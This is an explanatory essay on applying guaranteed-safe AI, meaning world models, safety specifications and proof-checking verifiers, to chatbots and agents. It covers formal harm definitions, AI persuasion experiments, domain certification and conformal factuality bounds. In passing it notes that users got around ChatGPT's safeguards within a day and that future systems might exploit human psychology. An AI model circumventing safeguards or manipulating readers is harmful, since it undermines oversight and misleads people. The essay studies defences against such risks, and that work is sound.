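# Applying Guaranteed-Safe AI to Language-Model Assistants and General Agents

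## What guaranteed-safe AI is, and how a general assistant differs from its usual cases

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system's output takes effect only after a separate program has shown mathematically that the output stays within stated limits on harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Several of the seventeen authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, already had research programmes of this kind, and the paper sets out what those programmes share. The authors call the July 2024 revision a position paper. It argues for a line of research and reports no experiments of its own.

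The usual candidates for such a guarantee are machines with a narrow job, such as an aircraft's control system. Most people instead encounter AI as a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, which responds to almost anything a person types. Whether the guarantees can apply to such models depends on what exactly the guarantees consist of.

Dalrymple and colleagues start from a weakness of testing, which is that it can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. Before a release, developers rely on red-teamers, people who try to provoke bad behaviour, and then fix the problems the red-teamers find. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Society demands stronger evidence of safety for aircraft and nuclear plants, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the same standard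 for AI systems that could do comparable damage.

### The three components and the guarantee

A world model is a mathematical description of how a given AI output would affect the world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that an output meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. A certificate is the evidence the verifier accepts, such as a formal proof or a proved bound.

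The AI system itself can be completely opaque, because the guarantee covers its outputs, and none of them reaches the world without the verifier's approval. Steve Omohundro, one of the co-authors, describes a setup in which the AI can do any computation it wants but must submit both a solution and a proof, and a gatekeeper program checks the proof before letting the solution through. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one with little computation. People therefore need to trust only that code and the two mathematical documents, the model and the specification.

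For an output *a*, a world model *W* and a specification *S*, the guarantee is

P(the effects of *a* violate *S*, according to *W*) ≤ ε

where ε is the probability of failure that people have agreed to tolerate. An ordinary proof of safety is the case ε = 0. Dalrymple and colleagues attach three conditions to the definition of a guaranteed-safe system:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle.
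- The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model.
- The world model covers every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

The formal version in their appendix is more general because it certifies a policy. A policy is a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes that number or finds upper and lower bounds on it, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. So for a single output, the inequality above has to hold for every distribution in the set.

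### Sound bounds and models without probabilities

A guarantee does not require a prediction, which partly answers the objection that nobody can predict the world well enough to prove anything about it. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which she writes as a co-author speaking only for herself, gives the example of a model that puts the temperature of some system below 50 degrees. The temperature could be 12 or 49 and the model would still be right. If the specification forbids only temperatures above 50, that bound is enough for the verifier. Such a model is called sound, meaning that whatever one can derive from it is true, though many true things may not be derivable from it. Likewise, a sound bound is a limit, possibly a loose one, that the true value never exceeds if the model's assumptions hold.

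According to the abstract of the revised paper, the world model should handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is expressed as probabilities, which the model includes where there are good grounds for them. Knightian uncertainty, a term from economics, applies where there are no such grounds. It is handled with a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, so a proof must hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this treatment for human behaviour in particular. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general AI. Listing a class of things a person might do is much easier.

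A cautious verifier rejects some outputs that would have been fine. Ammann gives the example of certifying that a virus cannot infect a human. One could compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let it in. This avoids simulating a whole body, but she accepts that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. In the extreme case, a bound is sound but useless, such as "the probability of harm is at most 1", which is true of everything. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, thinks most of the programme will end up with bounds like this. In a comment under Ammann's post, he calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. Their disagreement is about what to expect, since neither offers a demonstration in an open-ended domain.

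Guarantees also differ in strength. Ammann distinguishes a plain proof ("subsystems A and B will never run at the same time"), a sound bound ("there is at most a 1% chance that subsystem C exceeds 15°C"), and an estimate that would converge on a correct bound if the computation ran forever. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI admits all three. But for a gate that must release or withhold an output immediately, a converging estimate is a poor substitute for a proof or a sound bound, because the current estimate may be wrong by an unknown amount. Dalrymple and colleagues seem to agree. On their scale of verifiers from 0 to 10, they reserve the phrase "strong guarantees" for levels 8 and above, where one at least knows how much of the space of possibilities the check has not yet covered.

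### Outputs and outcomes

Some specifications concern only the relation between an AI system's input and its output, such as "the answer contains no web address" or "the returned list is the original list in alphabetical order". These can be checked from the input and output alone. Other specifications concern the relation between the input and the *outcome*, meaning what happens afterwards, such as "nobody who follows this answer gets hurt" or "the payment reaches the right supplier". Dalrymple and colleagues write that without a world model one can verify only input-output specifications, and that the specifications people care about are often input-outcome ones.

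For assistants, it matters a great deal whether a proof covers only the output or also what happens as a result. A proof about the output alone is very strong because it holds in any world, but it certifies only the properties named in the specification. For example, a proof that a list is in alphabetical order would hold even if it were a list of poisons. A proof about outcomes is more useful to the person affected, but it is only as good as the world model it relies on.

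Many tasks fall in between. One of the paper's examples is translating a program from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain classes of security hole. The world model only has to describe which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

### A controller, and then an assistant

Suppose an AI system runs the heater of a tank whose contents must never exceed 50°C. Engineers supply a small world model in which the temperature rises by 0 to 3 degrees each minute with the heater on, the temperature does not rise with the heater off, and the thermometer is wrong by at most half a degree. The model contains no probabilities. The one-line specification requires the temperature to stay at or below 50°C.

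Each minute the AI proposes "on" or "off", and the verifier allows "on" only if the thermometer reads 46.5 or less. Such a reading means the true temperature is at most 47, and a minute of heating adds at most 3, which keeps the temperature at or below 50. With the heater off, a temperature at or below 50 doesn't rise above 50. So if the tank starts at or below the limit, it stays there for as long as the model holds, whatever the AI proposes and for whatever reason.

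A fire next to the tank would make the model inaccurate. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup when observations stop matching the model, as they would if the temperature rose with the heater off. They also show how uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ in each of *n* steps, a policy proved safe relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million per minute, this bound is about 99% for a week of heating, but if δ is one in a thousand, it falls to 37% after 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

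Now put a general assistant in the controller's place, and let someone type: "Should I stop taking this medicine?"

The world model has to include facts that the question leaves out, such as which medicine it is, the dose, the illness it treats and what else the person takes. It needs enough physiology to predict what stopping would do to this person. It also has to model how the reader might respond, since they may stop that evening, halve the dose, ring a doctor, misread the answer or ignore it. Dalrymple and colleagues list a medical diagnosis agent among their examples, some of which they describe as ambitious and not yet realised. They say its world model should cover the human body and environmental factors, but they do not mention what patients do with the advice. The δ of the previous calculation also has no obvious value here, because nobody knows how often a model of an unknown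 reader would be wrong.

The specification is no easier to write. "At or below 50" becomes "the reader does not come to harm", which requires a definition of harm. The paper's appendix offers a causal one. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, the level one would normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose the medicine prevents strokes but makes the person feel sick every day. Whether "keep taking it" is harmful depends on the default, which could be how she feels now, how she would feel if she had never been ill, or what a competent doctor would have achieved for her. Somebody must set the utilities and defaults, for her and for everyone else who might ask, before the definition can be applied. The authors call their definition a starting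 point and say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

The verifier cannot prove anything until both of these exist. If a nondeterministic model lets the reader do anything at all, almost every answer has some possible reaction that ends badly, so the verifier can prove only a trivial bound. Narrowing the set, say to readers who follow the instructions exactly, makes useful bounds possible again but relies on an assumption about people that may well be false. Blocking the answer does not help much either. The tank has a safe fallback because "off" never violates the specification, but silence could be the most harmful output for someone who is having an allergic reaction to the medicine and needs to be told to stop taking it.

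### What the authors claim about general assistants

Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing a specification is routine for automated controllers. They add that services built for one task often allow a definition of safety that fits the context, such as rules of lawful driving for a car, while general-purpose assistants "may require specifications that invoke broad definitions of harm". Their example of a specification that is hard to write is a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice.

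Ammann considers guaranteed-safe AI a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid. She does not think it promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it formally. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of current and near-future AI to show that it is important, even if different people often make the two arguments. This is a fair objection to anyone who offers guaranteed-safe AI as the answer for AI in general. Ammann, however, says that it will not solve everything, and hopes to cover more domains by building many narrow applications with a common method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which cites the paper, lists safety by design among its research directions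 and describes world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct".

Her concession, however, covers only conversation, and the systems that converse also do other things. The paper names a general language model of the GPT-4 or Claude type as the AI system for translating C into Rust, and the same kind of system answers the question about the medicine. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that one can sometimes specify safety for a whole system even when one cannot specify it for one of the parts. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" is a workable requirement. Similarly, one can write a rule about which payments may leave an account without a theory of what makes a good email.

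### The routes by which an output reaches the world

A general assistant here means a language-model system that answers open-ended requests in text. An agent is a language-model system that acts over several steps by making tool calls, which are structured requests to another program, for instance to send an email, delete a file or make a payment. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, and left out chatbots that do no planning. Even for agents, they conclude that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task.

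What a certificate would have to cover depends on what lies between the output and its effects:

- Text that a person reads. Everything that follows passes through the reader's beliefs and choices, so an outcome guarantee needs a model of the reader.
- Code. A computer executes it according to fixed rules, and a specification can often refer to the program alone.
- A plan, which Dantas and colleagues define as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's set of tools. Someone can check it before anything happens, provided that a model exists of what each action does.
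- A tool call. It takes effect at once, but it arrives in a fixed format at a known point, where a program can allow or block it.
- A high-consequence action, whose worst outcome is severe or irreversible enough to justify demanding a certificate first. Such an action may well arrive as a tool call. It gets a place of its own because the stakes can justify the cost of a world model that nobody would build for an ordinary email.

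## Advice and conversation: effects that pass through human readers

Text affects the world only when somebody reads it, so a guarantee about the outcome of a conversation has to cover the reader as well as the chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. This rule is hard to formalize for several reasons.

One reason is that, as with the question about the medicine, harm depends on facts missing from the conversation. "Take ibuprofen for the headache" is reasonable advice for most adults and dangerous for someone with a bleeding stomach ulcer. The sentence is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the text alone whether it is safe. The chatbot could ask about ulcers first, but the guarantee would then depend on the reader knowing the answer and giving it truthfully. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a robust version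 of the rule would need a very detailed world model.

The word "harmful" is also hard to define. Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman to leave a secure job for one she prefers, and two years later she is happier but poor. Her parents and her friends may disagree about whether the advice harmed her even if they agree on everything that happened. People can leave such disputes unresolved, but a verifier needs a definition that settles them in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues expect similar problems with "never lie" and "always follow instructions".

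One possible substitute is a rule that the chatbot must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. Nobody would then have to predict what happens to the reader, but someone would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is difficult while the network remains a black box. The rule also gives up one of the attractions of guaranteed-safe AI, that the system itself can stay opaque. Even with a perfect extraction method, a chatbot that falsely believed two medicines were safe together could recommend the combination without breaking the rule.

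Another option is to replace harm with something easier to measure, such as how often users complain about an answer. Here Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Complaints may track harm fairly well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for few complaints.

The paper's medical diagnosis agent has only an informal specification so far. The agent should diagnose diseases precisely from the patient's symptoms, give insight into their causes, and recommend precise and effective treatments. A formal specification has to yield a number that the verifier can compute or bound, and the word "precisely" doesn't define one. Symptoms often fit several diseases, so someone has to decide how probable a diagnosis must be before the agent may state it, and for which population of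 patients. Defining "effective" requires a comparison treatment, a time span, and a rule for treatments that cure most people and kill a few. The requirements also describe only good performance and set no limit on harm. One can write formal rules for parts of the job, such as a maximum dose for a given body weight, but these restrict what the agent writes and don't determine what happens to the patient.

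### Formal definitions of harm

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) is the most developed attempt to make "harm" precise. It responds to a philosophical literature in such disarray that the philosopher Ben Bradley had called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed doing without the concept. Halpern is also a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper.

Their definition, which uses the default utilities of the previous section, says that an action *x* harms a person if the outcome *o* is worse than the default *d*, and if doing *x* rather than some alternative *x′* caused *o* rather than a better outcome *o′*. Applying it requires a causal model, which is a list of variables and equations that determine some of them from others. It also requires the *context*, which fixes the background variables, such as which illness a person has.

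"Caused" has a technical meaning here. It is enough that *x′* would have led to *o′* with certain other variables held at their actual values. This deals with cases such as a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. A simple comparison with and without the heart attack finds no harm, because he would have died anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack.

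Whether someone counts as harmed depends heavily on the default chosen for comparison. A waiter who receives no tip is harmed if the default is to get one, as in the United States, but not in a country where nobody expects tips, even if the causal model and the utilities are the same. Beckers and colleagues also describe a patient who dies because an automated system overlooked an operable tumour that a human would probably have found. The family compares the outcome with what a human would have achieved. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than humans overall, and that one should compare only outcomes possible under the policy of using it. The definition identifies what they disagree about without resolving it. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage and give no general method for choosing defaults.

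That may be an advantage for a court, but a verifier must have the default before it can start, along with the causal model, the context, the utilities and the set of alternative actions. In a conversation, the alternatives are all the other replies the chatbot could have given. With so many of them, some other reply would often have turned out better, so the requirement of a better alternative excludes very little, and whether a reply counts as harmful depends almost entirely on *d*.

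The choice of default can reverse the advice. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the amount of harm as the shortfall of the actual outcome from either the default or the better alternative, whichever is lower. One of its examples is a patient whom medication keeps stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would probably cure her completely but carries a small risk of death. If the default is full health, surgery minimises expected harm. If the default is 0.5 because she has become used to life on the medication, staying on it minimises expected harm. Two verifiers with different defaults could therefore release opposite recommendations for the same patient, each with a valid proof.

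Different definitions of harm also give different harm rates. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive under either treatment. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, compares each action with a default action, here no treatment. Treatment 1 then harms nobody, and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, those it kills who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options at once and take a cure as the default, which gives harm rates of 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. If the limit on harm were 5%, Treatment 1 would be acceptable under the first definition but not the second.

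Each side has a good objection to the other. Beckers and colleagues point out that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. In reply, *Counterfactual harm* describes a case in which Alice robs Bob and Eve then gives him the same amount. Bob ends with what he had at the start, so if that amount is the default, the robbery does not count as harm under the definition by Beckers and colleagues.

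Deciding whether an action caused harm is also computationally intractable in general, as Beckers and colleagues prove, and the running time probably grows exponentially in the number of variables. They do not expect this to matter much in practice because they think the relevant models will be small. That seems right for a car about to hit a fence, but a conversation can affect someone's health, savings and marriage, and a model that covers all of these would be large.

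### Readers who might do anything

Even if people agree on a definition of harm, the verifier still needs a model of what a reader will do with a message. Dalrymple and colleagues would use a nondeterministic model, which allows a set of behaviours, each of which may involve chance. The question about the medicine suggested that such a model guarantees little if the reader may do anything at all, and a short derivation makes this exact.

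Call the set of allowed reader behaviours *H*. For a behaviour *h* in *H*, let *r_h(m)* be the probability that harm follows when the reader receives message *m*, and *r_h(silence)* the probability that it follows when the chatbot sends nothing. One can then score a message by its largest excess risk over silence:

R(m) = the maximum, over all *h* in *H*, of [*r_h(m)* − *r_h(silence)*]

The verifier releases *m* if R(m) is at most some tolerance ε.

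Suppose *H* contains every behaviour. For any message *m*, *H* includes a reader who does something harmful if *m* arrives and is otherwise safe. For this reader the risk is 1 with the message and 0 without it, so R(m) = 1. "Drink some water" and a recipe for poison both score 1. Silence scores 0, so only silence passes for any tolerance below 1.

If *H* contains only readers who ignore what they read, the risk is the same with and without the message. Every message then scores 0 and passes, including the recipe for poison.

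A useful guarantee needs a set somewhere between these extremes, and small changes to it matter a great deal. Take the message "Do not take more than two tablets." Readers who follow it are safe. If *H* also includes a reader who misses the word "not", the message fails, as do most warnings. One could exclude this reader, but such readers exist. The definition also permits allowing the mistake with a probability of at most one in a thousand, but someone then has to find out whether that bound is correct, including for people who are tired, frightened or reading in a second language.

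Changing the comparison doesn't help. If each message is compared with silence, silence scores 0 by construction, which is the same defect that Beckers and colleagues find in "no treatment" as a default. If each message is instead compared with a competent doctor's reply, and *H* contains every behaviour, only the doctor's exact words pass, because *H* then includes a reader who is harmed by any other reply.

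The heater example in the previous section avoided this problem because engineers can measure how fast a tank warms up. "Between 0 and 3 degrees a minute" is a modest claim about physics, and it is enough for the proof. *H* has to contain a comparable claim about how far a message can change what people do. The verifier can work out what follows from that claim, but the reader's safety depends on whether the claim is true. So *H* has to encode a validated theory of how people respond to text, whether researchers write it by hand or a machine learns it from data.

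### Experiments on what AI text does to people

The largest direct evidence on this point comes from four preregistered persuasion experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI system or human persuader, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

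In the first two experiments, AI systems moved opinions an average of 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. Elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

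The fourth experiment measured an action, namely how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity added 6.6 pence.

These results rule out the convenient version of *H* in which readers ignore what they read. They also count against the weaker assumption that readers can protect themselves by noticing false statements. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims, about 37 per conversation for the AI. These findings suggest that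 user complaints are a poor proxy for harm, at least where the harm comes from false statements.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI at human message lengths and typing speeds. Under these limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation and its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received coaching. Limiting length and speed can therefore weaken persuasion, but the slower AI was still about as persuasive as the best humans in the study. The experiment also measured an average effect for one set of models and topics, which doesn't set an upper limit on how persuasive another short message could be.

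The effect also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision. A safety case might use this fading as evidence about slow changes of opinion, but it doesn't prevent immediate harm, such as when a reader stops taking a medicine on the evening of the conversation.

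There are good reasons not to treat these figures as rates of harm. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade, but most people who ask for advice are not asking to have their political views changed. One of the measured outcomes, donating to a children's charity, is not a harm. The participants had volunteered for online surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently. They also cite earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so one can't simply convert points on an opinion scale into actions. Validating *H* would require experiments on the actions that matter, but researchers cannot ethically give people dangerous medical advice to see what they do.

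### From an average to a single reader

Even an ideal experiment would measure only average effects, and the effect on the person asking the question could differ. Each participant either has the conversation or doesn't, so nobody observes what the same person would have done in the other case. *What's the Harm?* (2022) makes the general point that a change with an average effect of zero can still leave a sizable group worse off.

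The size of the gap is easy to calculate for an outcome that is either bad or fine. Suppose a trial finds that the outcome is bad for a share *p₁* of people who read a message and a share *p₀* of people who don't. The share whom the message harmed, meaning those who did badly with it and would have been fine without it, then lies between

max(0, *p₁* − *p₀*) and min(*p₁*, 1 − *p₀*).

If both shares are 2%, the average effect is zero. The message may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have harmed 2% of readers and saved a different 2% from harm. The trial alone cannot distinguish these cases, however many people take part. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a randomised trial shows the distribution of outcomes in each group, but not what outcome each participant would have had in the other group.

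A cautious verifier has to use the upper end of the range. In this example that is 2%, or 20,000 times a tolerance of one in a million, and it stays at 2% as long as 2% of readers do badly for any reason. *What's the Harm?* narrows the range with pre-trial information about participants, such as age or medical history. That lowers the upper end only if the information identifies a group in which bad outcomes are so common that *p₁* + *p₀* is greater than 1, which will rarely happen with serious harms.

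One could settle for a limit on *p₁* − *p₀*, the average excess risk, which a trial can estimate. This rule allows a message that harms some readers as long as it rescues as many others. Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute in medicine over whether such a trade is acceptable. Dawid and Senn defend the standard practice of treating patients if the average effect is positive, while Mueller and Pearl take "first do no harm" to mean that harms should count for more than benefits of the same size. A chatbot operator could reasonably side with Dawid and Senn. It would then have evidence that its chatbot does more good than harm overall, but it could not assure any particular reader that a reply won't harm them.

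Measuring rare harms also takes many conversations. If researchers observe *n* independent conversations and none ends badly, they can be 95% confident that the rate of bad outcomes is below roughly 3/*n*. A harm-free trial as large as all four persuasion experiments combined would put that limit at about 1 in 6,300. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million harm-free conversations, with follow-up of every reader, for one version of one chatbot. The result would still be a statistical estimate that assumes future readers behave like past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same concern about self-driving cars, whose safety record over a million miles may stop applying if human drivers get used to them and start driving more aggressively around them. Readers may also behave differently once they come to trust a chatbot.

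### One in a million at a billion conversations a week

Suppose that someone overcame all this and proved that each conversation has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each user has one conversation a week, the bound permits 1,200 harmful outcomes a week, or about 62,000 a year. Reducing that to one a year would require a bound of about 1 in 62 billion.

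Whether 1,200 harms a week is acceptable depends on what people would have done without the chatbot, how much good the other conversations do, and whether the harms are independent. If they are independent, the weekly count will hardly ever differ from its expected value by more than about 100. But the same model answers everybody, so its errors are not independent. One error about a common medicine reaches everyone who asks about it. A bound of one in a million per conversation also allows a one-in-a-million chance that a faulty update harms all 1.2 billion users in the same week.

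If the bound holds only on average over all conversations, the harm may also fall on a small group. Suppose 1.2 million of the users have a particular illness and all the harm falls on them. Their risk is then 1 in 1,000 per conversation, while the average remains 1 in a million. Beckers and colleagues think most people would judge a policy differently if all its victims came from an identifiable population. They suggest adding a penalty to the total when the average harm within a listed group exceeds the general average by a set amount. Someone has to list the groups first, though, and it is hard to know which to include when a system talks to the general public about any subject.

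### Which minds to model

The critic Andrew Dickson points out that a message may have many readers, not just the one assumed so far. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's prediction that we should not expect "chatbots that come with proofs that they will never misinform". Dickson argues that whoever builds the world model cannot know what the recipient will do with a reply. The recipient may post it on social media, use it in a political speech, or email it to a stranger on another continent. It is therefore unclear which parts of the world, or whose minds, the model should include. He adds that misinformation is hard to define, since even an authentic photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

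A sound bound can be loose, which gives Ammann a good answer to Dickson, who often argues as if a guarantee required precise simulation. But a loose bound doesn't help in this example, because every additional reader adds another set of behaviours to *H*. If *H* includes whatever strangers might do with a forwarded message, the score goes back to 1.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general defence, which is that every approach to safety relies on some assumptions about the world. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a specification holds, then presumably no other method can ensure it either. This seems correct, so Dickson's argument gives no reason to expect guarantees about conversation from testing or training. Those methods don't offer guarantees, but they can still be useful. A developer can test a chatbot, find that it usually gives sensible medical advice, and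 improve it where it doesn't, without knowing who will read the next answer.

Ammann, who concedes the chatbot case, also describes a more general limit. The approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions in ways the law of large numbers can't smooth out. Nobody knows when a particular household will boil a kettle, but a grid controller needs only the whole city's demand, which is predictable enough for engineers to plan around. When someone asks an assistant whether to stop a medicine, the outcome depends on that one person's actions, which, like a single household's, are hard to predict.

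In the same essay, she also suggests a way to avoid defining safety in full. Engineers sometimes pair an advanced controller with a simpler, trusted one and verify only that the advanced controller never takes the system to a state from which the simple one could not recover it. A chatbot has few ways to recover from a harmful message. It can send a correction, but by then the reader may have closed the window, acted on the first message or passed it on.

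The concession is slightly awkward for the programme, given the dangers it is meant to address. Some of the systems that Ammann wants to make usable might be able to model and exploit human psychology, so people can no longer safely interact with them directly. Greater persuasive ability strengthens the case for a guarantee about what a system tells people, but it also makes any restriction on *H* harder to justify. Ammann proposes containing such systems behind a verifier.

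## Guarantees about the text itself

A verifier with no model of the reader can still check an answer against an input-output specification. For an assistant, these specifications range from rules about the answer's form to a requirement that the answer be true.

### Form

A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one token. In grammar-constrained generation, the developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings the system may produce. Before each draw, the program excludes every token that would make it impossible to finish with a permitted string.

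Suppose an airline wants its assistant to record each refund decision as a yes or a no, followed by an amount between 0 and 500 euros. If a program restricts the model's output to a grammar that allows only this form, every record will have it, whatever the customer types and however badly the developer trained the model. The guarantee assumes only that the program applies the grammar correctly and that the output doesn't hit a length limit halfway through. It is useful for the software that reads the record next, but it doesn't ensure that the decision is correct, since "yes, 500" has the right form even if the airline owes the customer nothing.

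A strict enough grammar does control meaning. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe the extreme case, in which the system may return only answers from a pre-approved list. They accept that this makes the model much less useful. An approved answer may also be wrong for the question asked.

### Topic

No grammar defines "about health", but one can still limit how often a health chatbot says something unrelated to health. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this with two models. The main model *L* is a capable general model that writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The guide *G* is a much smaller model trained only on text from the permitted domain. It computes how probable *y* is without seeing the prompt. The system releases *y* only if

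log₂ [*L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*

where *N* is the number of tokens in *y* and *k* is a threshold that the operator chooses. If *y* fails, *L* tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then the system declines to answer. For every prompt *x* and every text *y*, this gives

P(the system outputs *y*, given *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*).

The bound follows from the test. A text that passes has *L*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*), so each attempt produces it with at most that probability, and the probability over at most *T* attempts is at most *T* times that. Because *G*(*y*) does not depend on the prompt, the bound holds for anything an attacker puts there, including tricks that nobody has invented yet.

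In tests on three domains, including medical questions, Emde and colleagues set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts. For 95% of the off-topic test texts, the bound was then below 1 in 10 billion. Tighter limits reduce accuracy. On a standard set of biomedical questions, the medical model scored 73.4% without the check, 66.7% when the bound for every off-topic test text had to be at most 1 in 100,000, and 47.7% when it had to be at most 1 in 10 billion.

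The bound is weaker than it looks because it applies to one exact text at a time. A message with 40 places where either of two words would do has about a trillion versions. If each version has a bound of one in 10 billion, the bounds add up to about 110, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot add up the bounds over all forbidden texts and instead use the worst case in a finite sample. They have therefore proved that the chatbot rarely produces any particular off-topic text they tested, but not that it rarely goes off topic.

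An on-topic answer can also be wrong. The guide is too crude to distinguish reliably between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so both "take these together" and "never take these together" might pass a health chatbot's check. The guide also evaluates the answer without the question, so it can miss a change of subject. In an example from Emde and colleagues, someone asks a tax chatbot how often to shower. The system may release the answer "Once a year" because it would be a normal sentence about tax returns.

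### Correctness on average

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, check whether answers are correct, and delete the doubtful parts. They adapt conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives error rates for a predictor without any assumption about how it works. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect *n* questions, let the model answer them, split each answer into separate claims, and have people mark each claim as right or wrong against a reference.
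2. Give each claim a reliability score, for instance by generating five more answers and counting how many repeat it.
3. For each question, find the lowest cut-off from which deleting every claim with a lower score leaves no wrong claims, and at which raising the cut-off further never brings one back.
4. Sort these *n* cut-offs and take number ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where α is the error rate the operator will accept and the brackets mean rounding up.
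5. For each new question, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off.

Everything left in the new answer is then correct with probability at least 1 − α. With 50 questions and α = 20%, step 4 selects the 41st cut-off. The new question's own cut-off is unknown, but it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore no higher than the selected one with probability 41/51, or about 80.4%.

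The crucial assumption, "equally likely," requires the old and new questions to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and their order carries no information.

With GPT-4, the procedure raised the share of entirely correct biographies from about 30% to 80% by deleting around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share of entirely correct answers from 78% to 93% by deleting about a quarter of the claims. The tests used 50 questions from each set, and Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves. They counted subjective claims as correct, which would include "quitting your job would be the brave choice".

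An empty answer also counts as correct, and deletion can make an answer more dangerous. Suppose the model writes that ibuprofen relieves headaches and that people with stomach ulcers should avoid it. If fewer of the extra answers mention ulcers, the warning gets the lower score and is deleted first, leaving a statement that is true but omits the risk.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. If a tenth of the questions concern drug interactions, a system can get all of those wrong and still reach 80% by answering 89% of the others correctly. The share of correct answers also depends on which calibration questions are used, so it may not be exactly 80% for a particular set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, this share varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Very small error rates require many calibration questions, because α cannot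 go below 1/(*n* + 1). For a limit of one in a million, people would have to check answers to 999,999 questions.

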